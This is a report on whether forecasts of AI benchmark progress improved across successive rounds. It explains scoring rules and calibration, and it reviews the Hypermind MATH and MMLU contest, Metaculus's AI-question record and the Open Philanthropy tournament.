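# Whether forecasts of AI progress improved from one forecasting round to the next

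## What counts as improvement in forecasts about AI

AI forecasting is the practice of predicting, usually in numbers, how quickly artificial intelligence will advance. Forecasters may estimate what score the best system will reach on a given test next year, or in which decade machines will be able to do most human work. Some are machine learning researchers answering a survey, and others post probabilities on public websites for interest or prize money. A third group, superforecasters, are generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Organizers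 choose domain experts, by contrast, for their professional knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record.

Since 2016, and more often since 2021, organizers have repeatedly asked forecasters such questions, and many of the outcomes are now known. Some early forecasts were much too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a contest in which test scores rose far beyond what most participants thought likely. A single miss like this proves little, because events correctly given a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. The next forecasting round (one dated collection of forecasts from a program that asks again later) is better evidence, because the forecasters know how the last round went and have had the chance to adjust.

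### Three ways of asking again

Organizers can repeat a question with a later date. For example, in 2021 they might ask for the best score on a test in June 2022, and a year later ask for the best score on the same test in June 2023. The errors from the two rounds are then on the same scale, so readers can compare them to see whether the forecasts got closer. If the participants changed between rounds, though, the group's forecasts may have improved when perhaps no individual's did.

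Survey researchers more often repeat a questionnaire with a new sample of people. Suppose that one year's respondents expect some capability in 2060 and the next year's expect it in 2050. Opinion in the field may have shifted, or the second sample may contain more optimists. Even with perfect sampling, such surveys measure only net change, the change in the group as a whole. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen, in *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*, distinguish this from gross change, the changes in individual members. If 30 people out of 100 raise their estimate by ten points and another 30 lower theirs by ten, net change is zero even though 60 people changed their estimates.

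Organizers need a panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly, to measure gross change. Of the three designs, only a panel can show individual learning, and only if questions from at least two rounds resolve, so that each person's earlier and later errors can be compared. Murphy and colleagues describe their survey as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Researchers had twice before built a partial panel by matching respondents in a later survey to their answers in an earlier one.

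Panel surveys also have drawbacks. Lipps (2020), in *Panel surveys*, warns that they cost more than repeated surveys of new samples and take considerable effort to maintain. Hillygus and Snell (2017), in a handbook chapter on panel surveys, discuss attrition, the loss of participants between rounds. If the worst forecasters drop out, average accuracy rises even though no one has improved. Comparing only people who took part in both rounds avoids this problem.

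### What the questions ask, and how they settle

Many AI forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems receive a score, usually the percentage they get right. FrontierMath, for example, consists of problems that a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on. Other forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Its 50% horizon will be longer, so forecasters have to specify the success rate.

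To resolve a forecasting question is to settle it by the known outcome, under rules that the organizers fixed in advance. Without such rules, two forecasters who disagreed can both claim to have been right. Good rules are hard to write. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis because so many respondents had misread it. When a question is repeated, the thing it measures may also have changed in the meantime. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that test procedures changed as well. A result of 60% on one version therefore does not show that a forecast of 60% on another was correct.

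### Measuring the error

For a question with a numerical answer, let m be the median forecast and y the result. "Median" has two meanings here. For one forecaster it is the value that he or she thinks equally likely to be exceeded or not, and for a group it is the middle value among the members' forecasts. The signed error is

e = y − m

so a positive error means that AI progressed further than the forecast. (On questions about dates the sign turns round, because an early arrival is the faster outcome.) Bias is error that keeps the same sign over many questions, and the average of e is the simplest measure of it. For a yes-no question the outcome minus the stated probability does the same job, provided that "yes" always stands for faster progress.

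Signed error ignores how unsure the forecaster was. A miss of 20 points is minor for someone who gave a range of 60 points and serious for someone who gave a range of ten. The outcome percentile takes account of this. If F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the result, then

outcome percentile = 100 × F(y)

A value of 50 means that the result fell on the median, and 99 that it was far higher than expected. Over many questions these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100; according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the statistical literature, a flat histogram of them is the usual informal sign of calibration. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A cruder check is coverage, the share of results that fall inside the forecasters' stated intervals, which for 90% intervals should be about nine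 in ten. (Metaculus, a large forecasting website, also uses "coverage" for the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had a prediction standing, which is a different thing.)

Calibration is not the whole of accuracy. A forecaster who says 50% to everything, on questions of which half come out "yes", is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. Scoring rules combine calibration with informativeness in one number. For yes-no questions the commonest is the Brier score. With p for the stated probability, and o equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

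Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The log score uses q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = average of ln q

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this form, where higher is better and the best possible score on a yes-no question is zero. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) puts a minus sign in front, so that lower is better, and published figures follow either convention. For numerical questions, q is the height of the forecast's probability curve at the actual result. The log score heavily penalizes false certainty. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A milder alternative for numerical questions is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is in effect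 the Brier score averaged over every threshold the result might have passed.

All of these scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the score were the probability placed on the actual outcome, for example, someone asked whether a fair die will show a six would score better on average by answering 5% than by answering the true 17%.

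A better score in a later round is weak evidence of improvement if the questions differ. A calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 on a toss-up and 0.09 on a question where the true probability is 90%. Scores also depend on luck. Metaculus ran a simulation on 64 of its yes-no questions about AI, assuming that the crowd's average probabilities were exactly right, and in nearly a quarter of the runs the crowd scored worse than the 0.207 it had actually received. If the true probability on each of 64 independent questions were 80%, the average Brier score would have a standard error of 0.03, so a fall from 0.21 to 0.19 between two such rounds could easily be due to chance.

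Waghmare and Ziegel list several statistical tests for a difference between two forecasters, but they describe comparing forecasts of the same outcomes, and successive rounds have different outcomes by definition. One way to address this is to also score a trend extrapolation, a forecast that merely continues the past rate of change, on each round's questions. If the human forecasters' scores improve relative to the extrapolation's from one round to the next, easier questions are less likely to explain the improvement.

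### How bias can vanish while calibration stays poor

Suppose a group forecasts the best score on two benchmarks, A and B, in two successive years. Each forecast is a bell curve whose 90% interval extends ten points on either side of the median. The numbers are invented.

| Round | Benchmark | Median forecast | 90% interval | Result | Signed error | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
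| 1 | A | 20 | 10–30 | 40 | +20 | 99.95 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20–40 | 50 | +20 | 99.95 |
| 2 | A | 60 | 50–70 | 80 | +20 | 99.95 |
| 2 | B | 75 | 65–85 | 55 | −20 | 0.05 |

In the first round, the average signed error is +20, so the forecasters raise their estimates sharply. In the second round, progress on A again exceeds their estimate by 20 points, while progress on B nearly stops and falls 20 points short. The average signed error is now (20 − 20) / 2 = 0, so the forecasters no longer underestimate progress on average. But the typical miss is still 20 points, and the average log score is −8.1 in both rounds. Both results again lie outside the 90% intervals, so coverage is still 0 out of 2. The forecasters raised their medians but kept their intervals just as narrow, although the first round had shown that they knew much less than the intervals implied.

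### Four verdicts

The rest of this report uses four verdicts to describe the change from a biased round to the next resolved round. "Corrected" means that the later round's results fell on both sides of the medians, with an average signed error near zero, and that coverage came close to its stated level. For yes-no questions, the second condition is that events happened about as often as the probabilities implied. "Partly corrected" means either that the error kept its sign but shrank by more than luck would explain, or that the bias went away but the intervals still missed too often. "Overcorrected" means that the error changed sign by more than luck would explain, as when forecasters who had underestimated progress raised their estimates so far that they overestimated it in the next round.

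"No measurable change" applies if luck could easily explain the difference, or if the two rounds can't be compared. The forecasters may still have improved, since this verdict describes only the evidence. If the error clearly grew in the same direction, none of the four verdicts fits, and the forecasts got worse. Some programs publish medians without intervals, so their forecasts can be judged only on bias.

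Luck can more easily explain one-sided results when there are few questions. If the medians are sound, each result has an even chance of landing above its median, so three out of three will land above one time in eight, which is unremarkable, and five out of five one time in 32. These odds overstate the evidence against the medians if one new AI model raised several of the scores at once, because the questions are then not independent. When small samples are used to check forecast intervals, misses are stronger evidence than hits. Two sound 90% intervals would both miss only one time in a hundred, so two misses out of two are fair evidence of overconfidence. Two hits out of two are almost no evidence that the intervals are sound, since intervals that catch the result only 70% of the time would do the same about half the time.

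By these tests, the invented group's verdict is "no measurable change". Its two errors in the first round had the same sign, which would happen by chance half the time, so they don't establish a bias that could later be corrected. But the outcomes fell outside all four of its intervals, which is strong evidence that it was overconfident. If the same pattern held over twenty independent questions per round, the verdict would be "partly corrected".

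### Updating and accuracy

All four verdicts need results, and forecasters often revise their predictions long before results exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, about nine months apart, raised their average estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040. This is updating, a change of forecast between rounds. Nobody can yet say whether it also made the forecasts more accurate, because the question is about 2040. Moving a technology's expected arrival from 2050 to 2040 cuts the error from ten years to zero if the technology arrives in 2040, but triples the error from five years to fifteen if it arrives in 2055.

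Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately. A group that revises in the same direction over many rounds has therefore probably been adjusting too slowly, judged by its own later forecasts. Whether those later forecasts are more accurate depends on the outcome.

The practical way to measure improvement is to use questions with short deadlines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of how accurate each type of forecaster is. Murphy and colleagues ask one panel about both near and distant deadlines, partly to find out whether the people who do best on the near questions hold different views about the distant ones. It is not yet known whether methods that improve accuracy on short-term questions also work on long-term ones.

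## The Hypermind contest on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Competitors predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Hypermind took new forecasts for June 2023 after the 2022 results were known, so the contest shows how the crowd responded to its errors on the same benchmarks.

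Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. Two more questions, about the computing power that different countries and organizations used, brought the total to $30,000. Most of the money was for the last two deadlines. The 2022 round had only $3,000, or about $500 per question. Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark, so the average competitor could expect to win roughly $8 on a 2022 question.

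### What the benchmarks measured

MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The system has to produce its own answer, so guessing rarely works. In August 2021 the best score was 6.9%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", written partly by members of Steinhardt's group, found that accuracy rose only very slowly as language models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. At least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

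MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school courses to professional exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Accounts of the best score in mid-2021 vary from 44% to just under 50%, and Steinhardt put expert performance at roughly 90%.

The other two benchmarks test vision. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs that a system must sort into ten categories, such as birds and trucks. In the adversarial version, an attacker makes tiny changes to the images to fool the system, and robustness is measured as the share it still classifies correctly. In Something Something v2, the system must recognize the actions in short videos of people doing simple things with everyday objects.

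### The first round, June 2022

Competitors entered probability distributions, which Hypermind combined into one forecast per question.

| Benchmark | Hypermind forecast | Result | Signed error | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

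Three of the four results were higher than forecast. This is weak evidence of bias, because even with unbiased medians, three or more of four results would be too high almost a third of the time. The size of the misses is more informative. The two vision results were some way from the middle of the forecast distributions, but the forecasters had given such values a reasonable probability. The MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tails. Well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss two or more of four results only about 5% of the time.

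Both large misses were on tests of language models, so the contest doesn't show that forecasters underestimated AI progress in general. They slightly overestimated progress on robustness. Steinhardt found this combination worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while robustness, which is important for safety, was not.

He also argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than Hypermind's crowd. In 2021 the crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH by June 2025 had astonished him, and he had doubted that even the top of his own range would include 50%. He believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, but this was a guess, because nobody had collected their forecasts. A year later, after seeing formal forecasts from AI experts, he rated them more highly.

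### A record on the last day

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

Until then the record had stood at about 7%. If the deadline had been June 29, the forecast of 12.7%, the contest's most famous miss, would have been nearly six points too high, and the average signed error over the four benchmarks would have been 0.8 points instead of 11.6.

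The crowd's series of forecasts for MATH would still have been too low if the 2022 question had closed earlier. In 2021 the crowd had also forecast 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025, and Minerva came within two points of the 2025 figure three years early. However, the size of the 2022 error, 37.6 points, does depend on the closing date, and so does any comparison between the 2022 and 2023 errors.

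### The cap on uncertainty

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution competitors could enter, and the limit varied from question to question. Eli Lifland, a competitor who published his reasoning, complained at the time that the limit made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. The limit may therefore have caused some of the apparent overconfidence.

Lifland later estimated how much the interface's limits had affected his forecasts. In his notes on MMLU, he had written, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread). He thought there was about a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the interface had been less restrictive. On MATH, he had not used all the width available. He would have liked to combine several curves to give more weight to high scores, but he was 90% sure that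 the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had a further check on MATH. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used different software with no cap. Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, so it would presumably have been far out in the tail of any forecast for 2022. Samotsvety's higher fee also makes it less plausible that Hypermind's small prizes explain the miss. (Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his surprise and the group's are not entirely separate pieces of evidence.)

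Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued in hindsight that forecasters in 2021 should have given even a score of 80% on MATH a probability above 5%, because few models had yet attempted MATH and scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland (2022), in *Personal forecasting retrospective*, accepted much the same criticism of his own forecasts. He had neglected how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise, and had underestimated the easy improvements that researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had drawn them to the field. Despite two bad misses, he came 70th out of 146 competitors in the contest's first year, slightly above average.

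Lifland also moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so the 14-year revision was in the right direction but too small.

### The second round, June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts and urged machine learning researchers to do the same. Metaculus opened questions on MATH and MMLU with the same June deadlines. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* told readers in its background text that the 2022 score had fallen well outside the Hypermind forecasters' intervals.

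A year later, the record on MATH was 69.6%, set by a team that had fine-tuned OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, to solve mathematics problems. GPT-4 as released held the MMLU record, at 86.4%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, compared these results with forecasts from the previous summer.

Hypermind's mid-July 2022 forecast for MATH was 64.1%, and the result fell within the crowd's range. Steinhardt judged that Hypermind had beaten Metaculus on this question, because its distribution was narrower and still included the answer. Hypermind's mid-July forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, almost 14 points too low, and the result was far outside the crowd's final distribution when the question closed in August.

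The Metaculus median for MATH was 74% in July, which was a little too high. Steinhardt's forecast was about a percentage point lower. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Metaculus users had expected slightly more progress than he did on both benchmarks. Since his larger error was the underestimate, he concluded that they had done marginally better. He ranked AI experts and then superforecasters from a 2022 tournament below himself and above Hypermind, although that tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023.

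Hypermind's forecasters had until August 14, four weeks after Steinhardt registered his forecast on July 17, but the extra time did not help them. In those weeks they could have read his post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), in which he wrote that their MMLU forecast looked too low.

His argument was simple arithmetic. The MMLU record of 67.5% belonged to Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind. On the 19 science and mathematics subjects Chinchilla averaged 54.9%, but Minerva scored 75%. Using the better model for each group of subjects would add

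(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and bring the total to 74.2%. Hypermind's median for the following June was thus lower than the score that two existing models could have reached together. Someone would still have had to train a single model with both strengths, and Steinhardt gave that a probability of about 65%.

### Right for the right reasons?

Steinhardt and his group made their forecast in a one-hour meeting, where they listed considerations, looked up figures and compared estimates. For MATH, they began with the record score's average rise of 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared, which would give 85.1% by June 2023 if it continued. Nearly all of that rise had come in a single day, so the trend was little more than a line between two points. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first leap, they guessed that MATH would advance at 60% of its earlier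 pace, which gave 71%.

They also estimated the chance of no significant progress on MATH. Record-setting language models had been appearing at about 1.7 a year, and if such releases arrive at random, there is an 18% chance of a year without one. The corresponding chance for papers aimed specifically at mathematics was 33%. Steinhardt put the overall chance at about 12%, after allowing for a link between the two and for the possibility that new models would not make full use of Minerva's methods. Hypermind's forecasters may have reasoned similarly, but they left no comparable record.

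Because he had published his reasons in advance, Steinhardt could later check them as well as the final numbers. In 2022 he had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and what each might add. In 2023 he estimated what had actually contributed. His estimates, in percentage points, were these:

| Source of improvement on MATH | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among many attempted answers | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
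| Fine-tuning on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training data overall | Overlooked | 2 |

Steinhardt called this "good but not great". He had named most of the sources, but he forgot that future models would train on more data and did not consider that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respect. For example, GPT-4's fine-tuning used only about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He had also thought mostly about better ways to prompt a finished model, but the reasoning gain seems to have come from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions.

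The right-hand column is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt was therefore comparing his 2022 guesses with further guesses.

His reasoning on MMLU was easier to check. He had expected the gains to come from general improvements in language models, not from work aimed at the benchmark, and GPT-4 set the record without special training when given five worked examples. He had given a 20% chance to advances in systems that look up information, but those played no part.

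### What two questions can show

Steinhardt attached the caveat "N=2" to his own success, and two results so near the middle of his distributions cannot show whether his uncertainty was the right size. If those distributions were roughly bell-shaped, a forecaster with the same medians and half the spread would have seen the results fall at about the 32nd and 80th percentiles, which is also unremarkable, and would have earned a slightly better log score on both questions.

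His success and Metaculus' are not independent either. He raised his MATH forecast after seeing the Metaculus median and left his MMLU forecast alone because it already agreed with the crowd's. The second round therefore largely tested one shared opinion, which did well.

The official MATH result also depended on a rule about training data. The team that scored 69.6% had also reported a gain of about ten points from a better method of choosing among attempted answers, but that version did not count because it was trained on data the rules excluded. Had it counted, the record would have been close to 80%, Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low instead of slightly too high, and Hypermind's error would have nearly tripled. The Metaculus crowd later raised its forecast. Its last median, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, was 76.3%,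 further from the official result than its median the previous July.

Comparing the forecasts with a simple extrapolation helps to separate judgment from luck. On MATH, continuing the past rate gave 85.1%, which was 15.5 points too high, and every human forecast was closer. On MMLU, which had the steadier trend, the record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Another year at that pace would have taken it from 67.5% to about 82%, an error of 4.5 points, while Hypermind's crowd forecast was off by 13.9 points.

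### Whether Hypermind's forecasters improved

On MATH and MMLU together, Hypermind's average signed error fell from 24 points in the first round to about 10 in the second, taking the mid-July medians as its second-round forecasts. Coverage rose from none out of two to one out of two. All of this apparent improvement comes from MATH, where the first-round error was so large because of Minerva's publication date. If the first round had closed a day earlier, the average error would have been only about two points, and the second round would have looked worse than the first.

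The error on MMLU grew from 10.4 points to 13.9. The forecasters seem to have expected slower progress than before, though they had good reason to expect faster progress. In 2021 they had predicted a rise of at least seven points in about ten months. In July 2022, after seeing a much larger rise, they predicted an increase of five points over the next year, and the actual increase was 18.9.

Old forecasts might explain this. In a comment on Steinhardt's second review, a contest participant asked whether the 2023 figures still included predictions from 2021 that forecasters had never updated. Steinhardt doesn't appear to have answered. A record can't go down, so any forecast below 67.5% had become impossible by July 2022, but one that was never updated could still lower the crowd's figure.

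The MATH forecasts are some evidence against the explanation that competitors left their old numbers in place. The forecast for June 2023 rose from 21% to 64.1%, which could hardly have happened if most people had not revised theirs. But competitors may have quickly updated their MATH forecasts after Minerva's surprising result and neglected MMLU, where the first miss was less dramatic. Steinhardt's review does not include the dates of individual revisions, which would settle the question. If the forecasts were out of date, the problem was more with how the contest was maintained than with the forecasters' judgment, but anyone relying on the published number would still have been misled.

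The same participant suggested other causes. He said Hypermind's traders were perhaps less informed than Metaculus forecasters, and that the interface still handled wide distributions badly. He also recalled that it displayed the current record, which may have drawn casual forecasters' predictions toward that figure. He did not forecast the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Steinhardt has since said that, in retrospect, Hypermind's forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard enough.

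Hypermind's forecasts showed no measurable change in accuracy between rounds. They were too low on both benchmarks in both rounds, and two questions per round are too few to distinguish a real reduction in bias from luck. The evidence of overconfidence is stronger. Three of the four results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, which would happen less than one time in 250 if the intervals were well calibrated and independent. However, the cap on spread must have contributed to these misses.

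The better forecasts of 2022 came mainly from people other than the first-round forecasters. Metaculus users had not taken part in the first round as a group, so their good result shows that a crowd could predict these benchmarks after Minerva, but not whether the crowd that failed in the first round had learned to do so. Steinhardt is the clearest case of someone changing his mind and then doing well, but he had not registered a formal forecast in 2021, so there is no earlier percentile to compare with his 41st and 66th.

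Steinhardt's review of the second round covers only half of the contest's benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, which he called the two most notable. It omits adversarial CIFAR-10, the only benchmark on which forecasters had overestimated progress in 2022, so it can't show whether they corrected an overestimate.

### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt published reviews for 2022 and 2023 but appears not to have published any for the last two deadlines, which carried most of the prize money.

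In its original 2021 forecasts, the Hypermind crowd predicted a top MATH score of 31% for June 2024. The record had already reached 69.6% a year before that date, so the forecast was at least 38 points too low. For June 2025 the crowd predicted 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a Metaculus question about the best result by January 1, 2025, resolved at 94.8%. The contest's forecast for the following June was therefore at least 42 points too low, and the result would have been far above even a range twice as wide.

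People disagreed about which results should count, so exact figures are harder to give. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code had scored 84.3% on MATH. Some readers of Steinhardt's review saw nothing in the newer Metaculus question that excluded this result. Another replied that the MATH questions assumed no calculators, since a short script can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer. If results that relied on running code were excluded, the record was still 69.6%.

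The Metaculus forecasts of July 2022 were much more accurate than Hypermind's from 2021, but they had the advantage of Minerva's result. Their median forecasts for MATH were 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025. The second was at least 6.8 points too low, since models had already reached 94.8% by January 2025. It implied that 12% of problems would remain unsolved, more than twice the actual share of at most 5.2%. The crowd had slightly overestimated MATH scores one year ahead but underestimated them three years ahead. For MMLU, the medians for the same dates were 88% and 93%. The best models passed 90%, but without an official result for June 2025, it's unclear whether the 93% forecast was too high or too low.

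By March 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the MATH score in June 2025 had risen to 97.2%. The question closed at the end of June and was scheduled to resolve on August 29, but Metaculus still listed it as awaiting resolution in October. The result would be little evidence of forecasting skill anyway, because a forecast of 97.2% can be too low by at most 2.8 points. As MATH scores approached 100%, errors were bound to shrink even if forecasters had not improved.

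## Metaculus's record on questions about AI

Metaculus users forecast MATH and MMLU scores well in 2023, but those were only two questions. Their record is weaker across the site's roughly 150 resolved questions about AI. Analysts examined that record four times between 2021 and 2023 and found that the forecasts were better than chance but worse than Metaculus forecasts on other subjects, with errors in both directions.

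### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus asks each user for a probability or, if the answer is a number or a date, for a probability curve. It publishes a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This median can fall even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60% on the first day, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws after the third day, it drops to 50%.

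For years the site also calculated a second forecast, the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and then "extremized" the result by moving it further from 50%. The usual reason for extremizing is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, which leaves the middle of the crowd's forecasts too close to 50%. On all questions that resolved in 2021, the two methods were nearly equal, with Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus prediction and 0.108 for the community forecast. The Metaculus prediction did better by a wider margin on yes-no questions about AI, scoring 0.182 against 0.207. Metaculus retired it in November 2024 and kept the community forecast.

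### The analyses of 2021 and early 2023

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes the first analysis, from July 2021, as weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred, the opposite of Hypermind's error on MATH. The analysis covered 64 resolved questions and used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

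Of the 64 questions, 41 were yes-no questions, mostly about whether some development would occur by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, a count of 11 or fewer would occur about one time in 40. But AI questions are not independent, since a slow few months can turn several answers to "no" at once. The questions were also short-term, with a median duration of 77 days. Some resolved "no" because nobody had attempted the task, or because a team had reached the required performance but had not submitted the result to a journal, which the rules also required. Forecasters may have understood the technology well enough but misjudged whether anyone would try to meet the conditions.

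The forecasts on the 16 numerical questions showed no bias toward faster or slower progress, with eight results on each side. But only two results fell inside the crowd's middle 50% interval, where about eight should have fallen. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated intervals would contain two or fewer of the 16 results roughly one time in 500. Both results inside the interval were counts of research papers, which are fairly easy to extrapolate. For one of the results outside it, cryptocurrency mining had pushed up the price of graphics chips.

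The remaining seven questions were about when something would happen, and six of the seven events came earlier than the crowd had expected. This is weak evidence that the crowd underestimated progress, because a question about a date resolves only once the event has happened, so events that come early resolve first. The author therefore checked all 41 date questions, resolved or not. The crowd had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of this check, and only two had happened. A third arguably should have counted, which would make the shortfall unremarkable.

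A second analysis, in March 2023, found that the community's Brier score was 0.237 on yes-no questions about AI and 0.126 across the whole site. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. Just over a third of the AI questions had resolved "yes", and someone who knew that share in advance and forecast it on every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. The community's forecasts a year before resolution were worse, scoring 0.254, though only 13 questions had been open that long.

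### Whether 0.207 is better than chance

Metaculus (2023) published a reply on May 30, after the second analysis had described its AI forecasts as close to random. Metaculus objected that the figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. Across all 64 resolved yes-no questions, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts, the community scored 0.207. (That there were also 64 questions in the 2021 analysis is a coincidence.)

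The main argument was that hard questions produce poor scores. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will average a score worse than 0.207 when the true probability is between 30% and 70%. Someone who entered random probabilities would average 0.33.

A short calculation supports Metaculus on the narrow point. If all 64 questions were coin flips, a forecaster whose probabilities differ from 50% by d would have an expected score of 0.25 + d², with a standard error of d/8. For any d, a score of 0.207 is at least 3.3 standard errors better than expected, which would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand. This again assumes the questions are independent.

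Beating a coin flip is a low standard, though. In the 2021 sample, where 11 of 41 developments occurred, answering 27% every time would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd's 0.203. Nobody could have known that rate beforehand, but a crowd that could tell likely developments from unlikely ones should have beaten a constant forecast.

Metaculus reported stronger results on 88 questions with numerical or date answers. The community's continuous ranked probability score, on which lower is better, was 0.096. A flat curve that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely would have scored 0.172. When the analysts resampled the questions to test for luck, the community did as badly as the flat curve less than one time in a thousand. On these questions, the weighted forecast scored 0.103, slightly worse than the plain median. One of the analysts explained in the comments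 that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that extremizing had increased the overconfidence.

Neither score shows whether the crowd expected too much progress or too little, because a miss in either direction affects both scores the same way. Metaculus deferred to the 2021 analysis on the direction of the errors because few questions had resolved since then.

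### The Open Philanthropy tournament

Two months later Prieto examined the direction of the forecasting errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, had commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the best forecasters. The set had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto used the weighted Metaculus prediction from when each question closed. He published his analysis through Open Philanthropy but said the conclusions were his own.

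For each question he calculated the outcome percentile, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. Across all 69 questions the percentiles were spread about evenly and a statistical test showed no sign of bias, but the results differed when he separated the questions by subject.

| Type of question | Example | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of text or image models | Progress underestimated |
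| Computing power | Performance of graphics chips per dollar | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Progress overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, within the range of luck |

The forecasters' errors had opposite signs and canceled out in the total. Errors on benchmark questions differed significantly from those on each other type of question (p < 0.01), though the difference was least certain for economic indicators. This also helps to reconcile Metaculus's record with that of Hypermind, whose crowd made its two big underestimates on benchmarks, because a crowd can underestimate how AI systems will do on tests while overestimating the industry around them.

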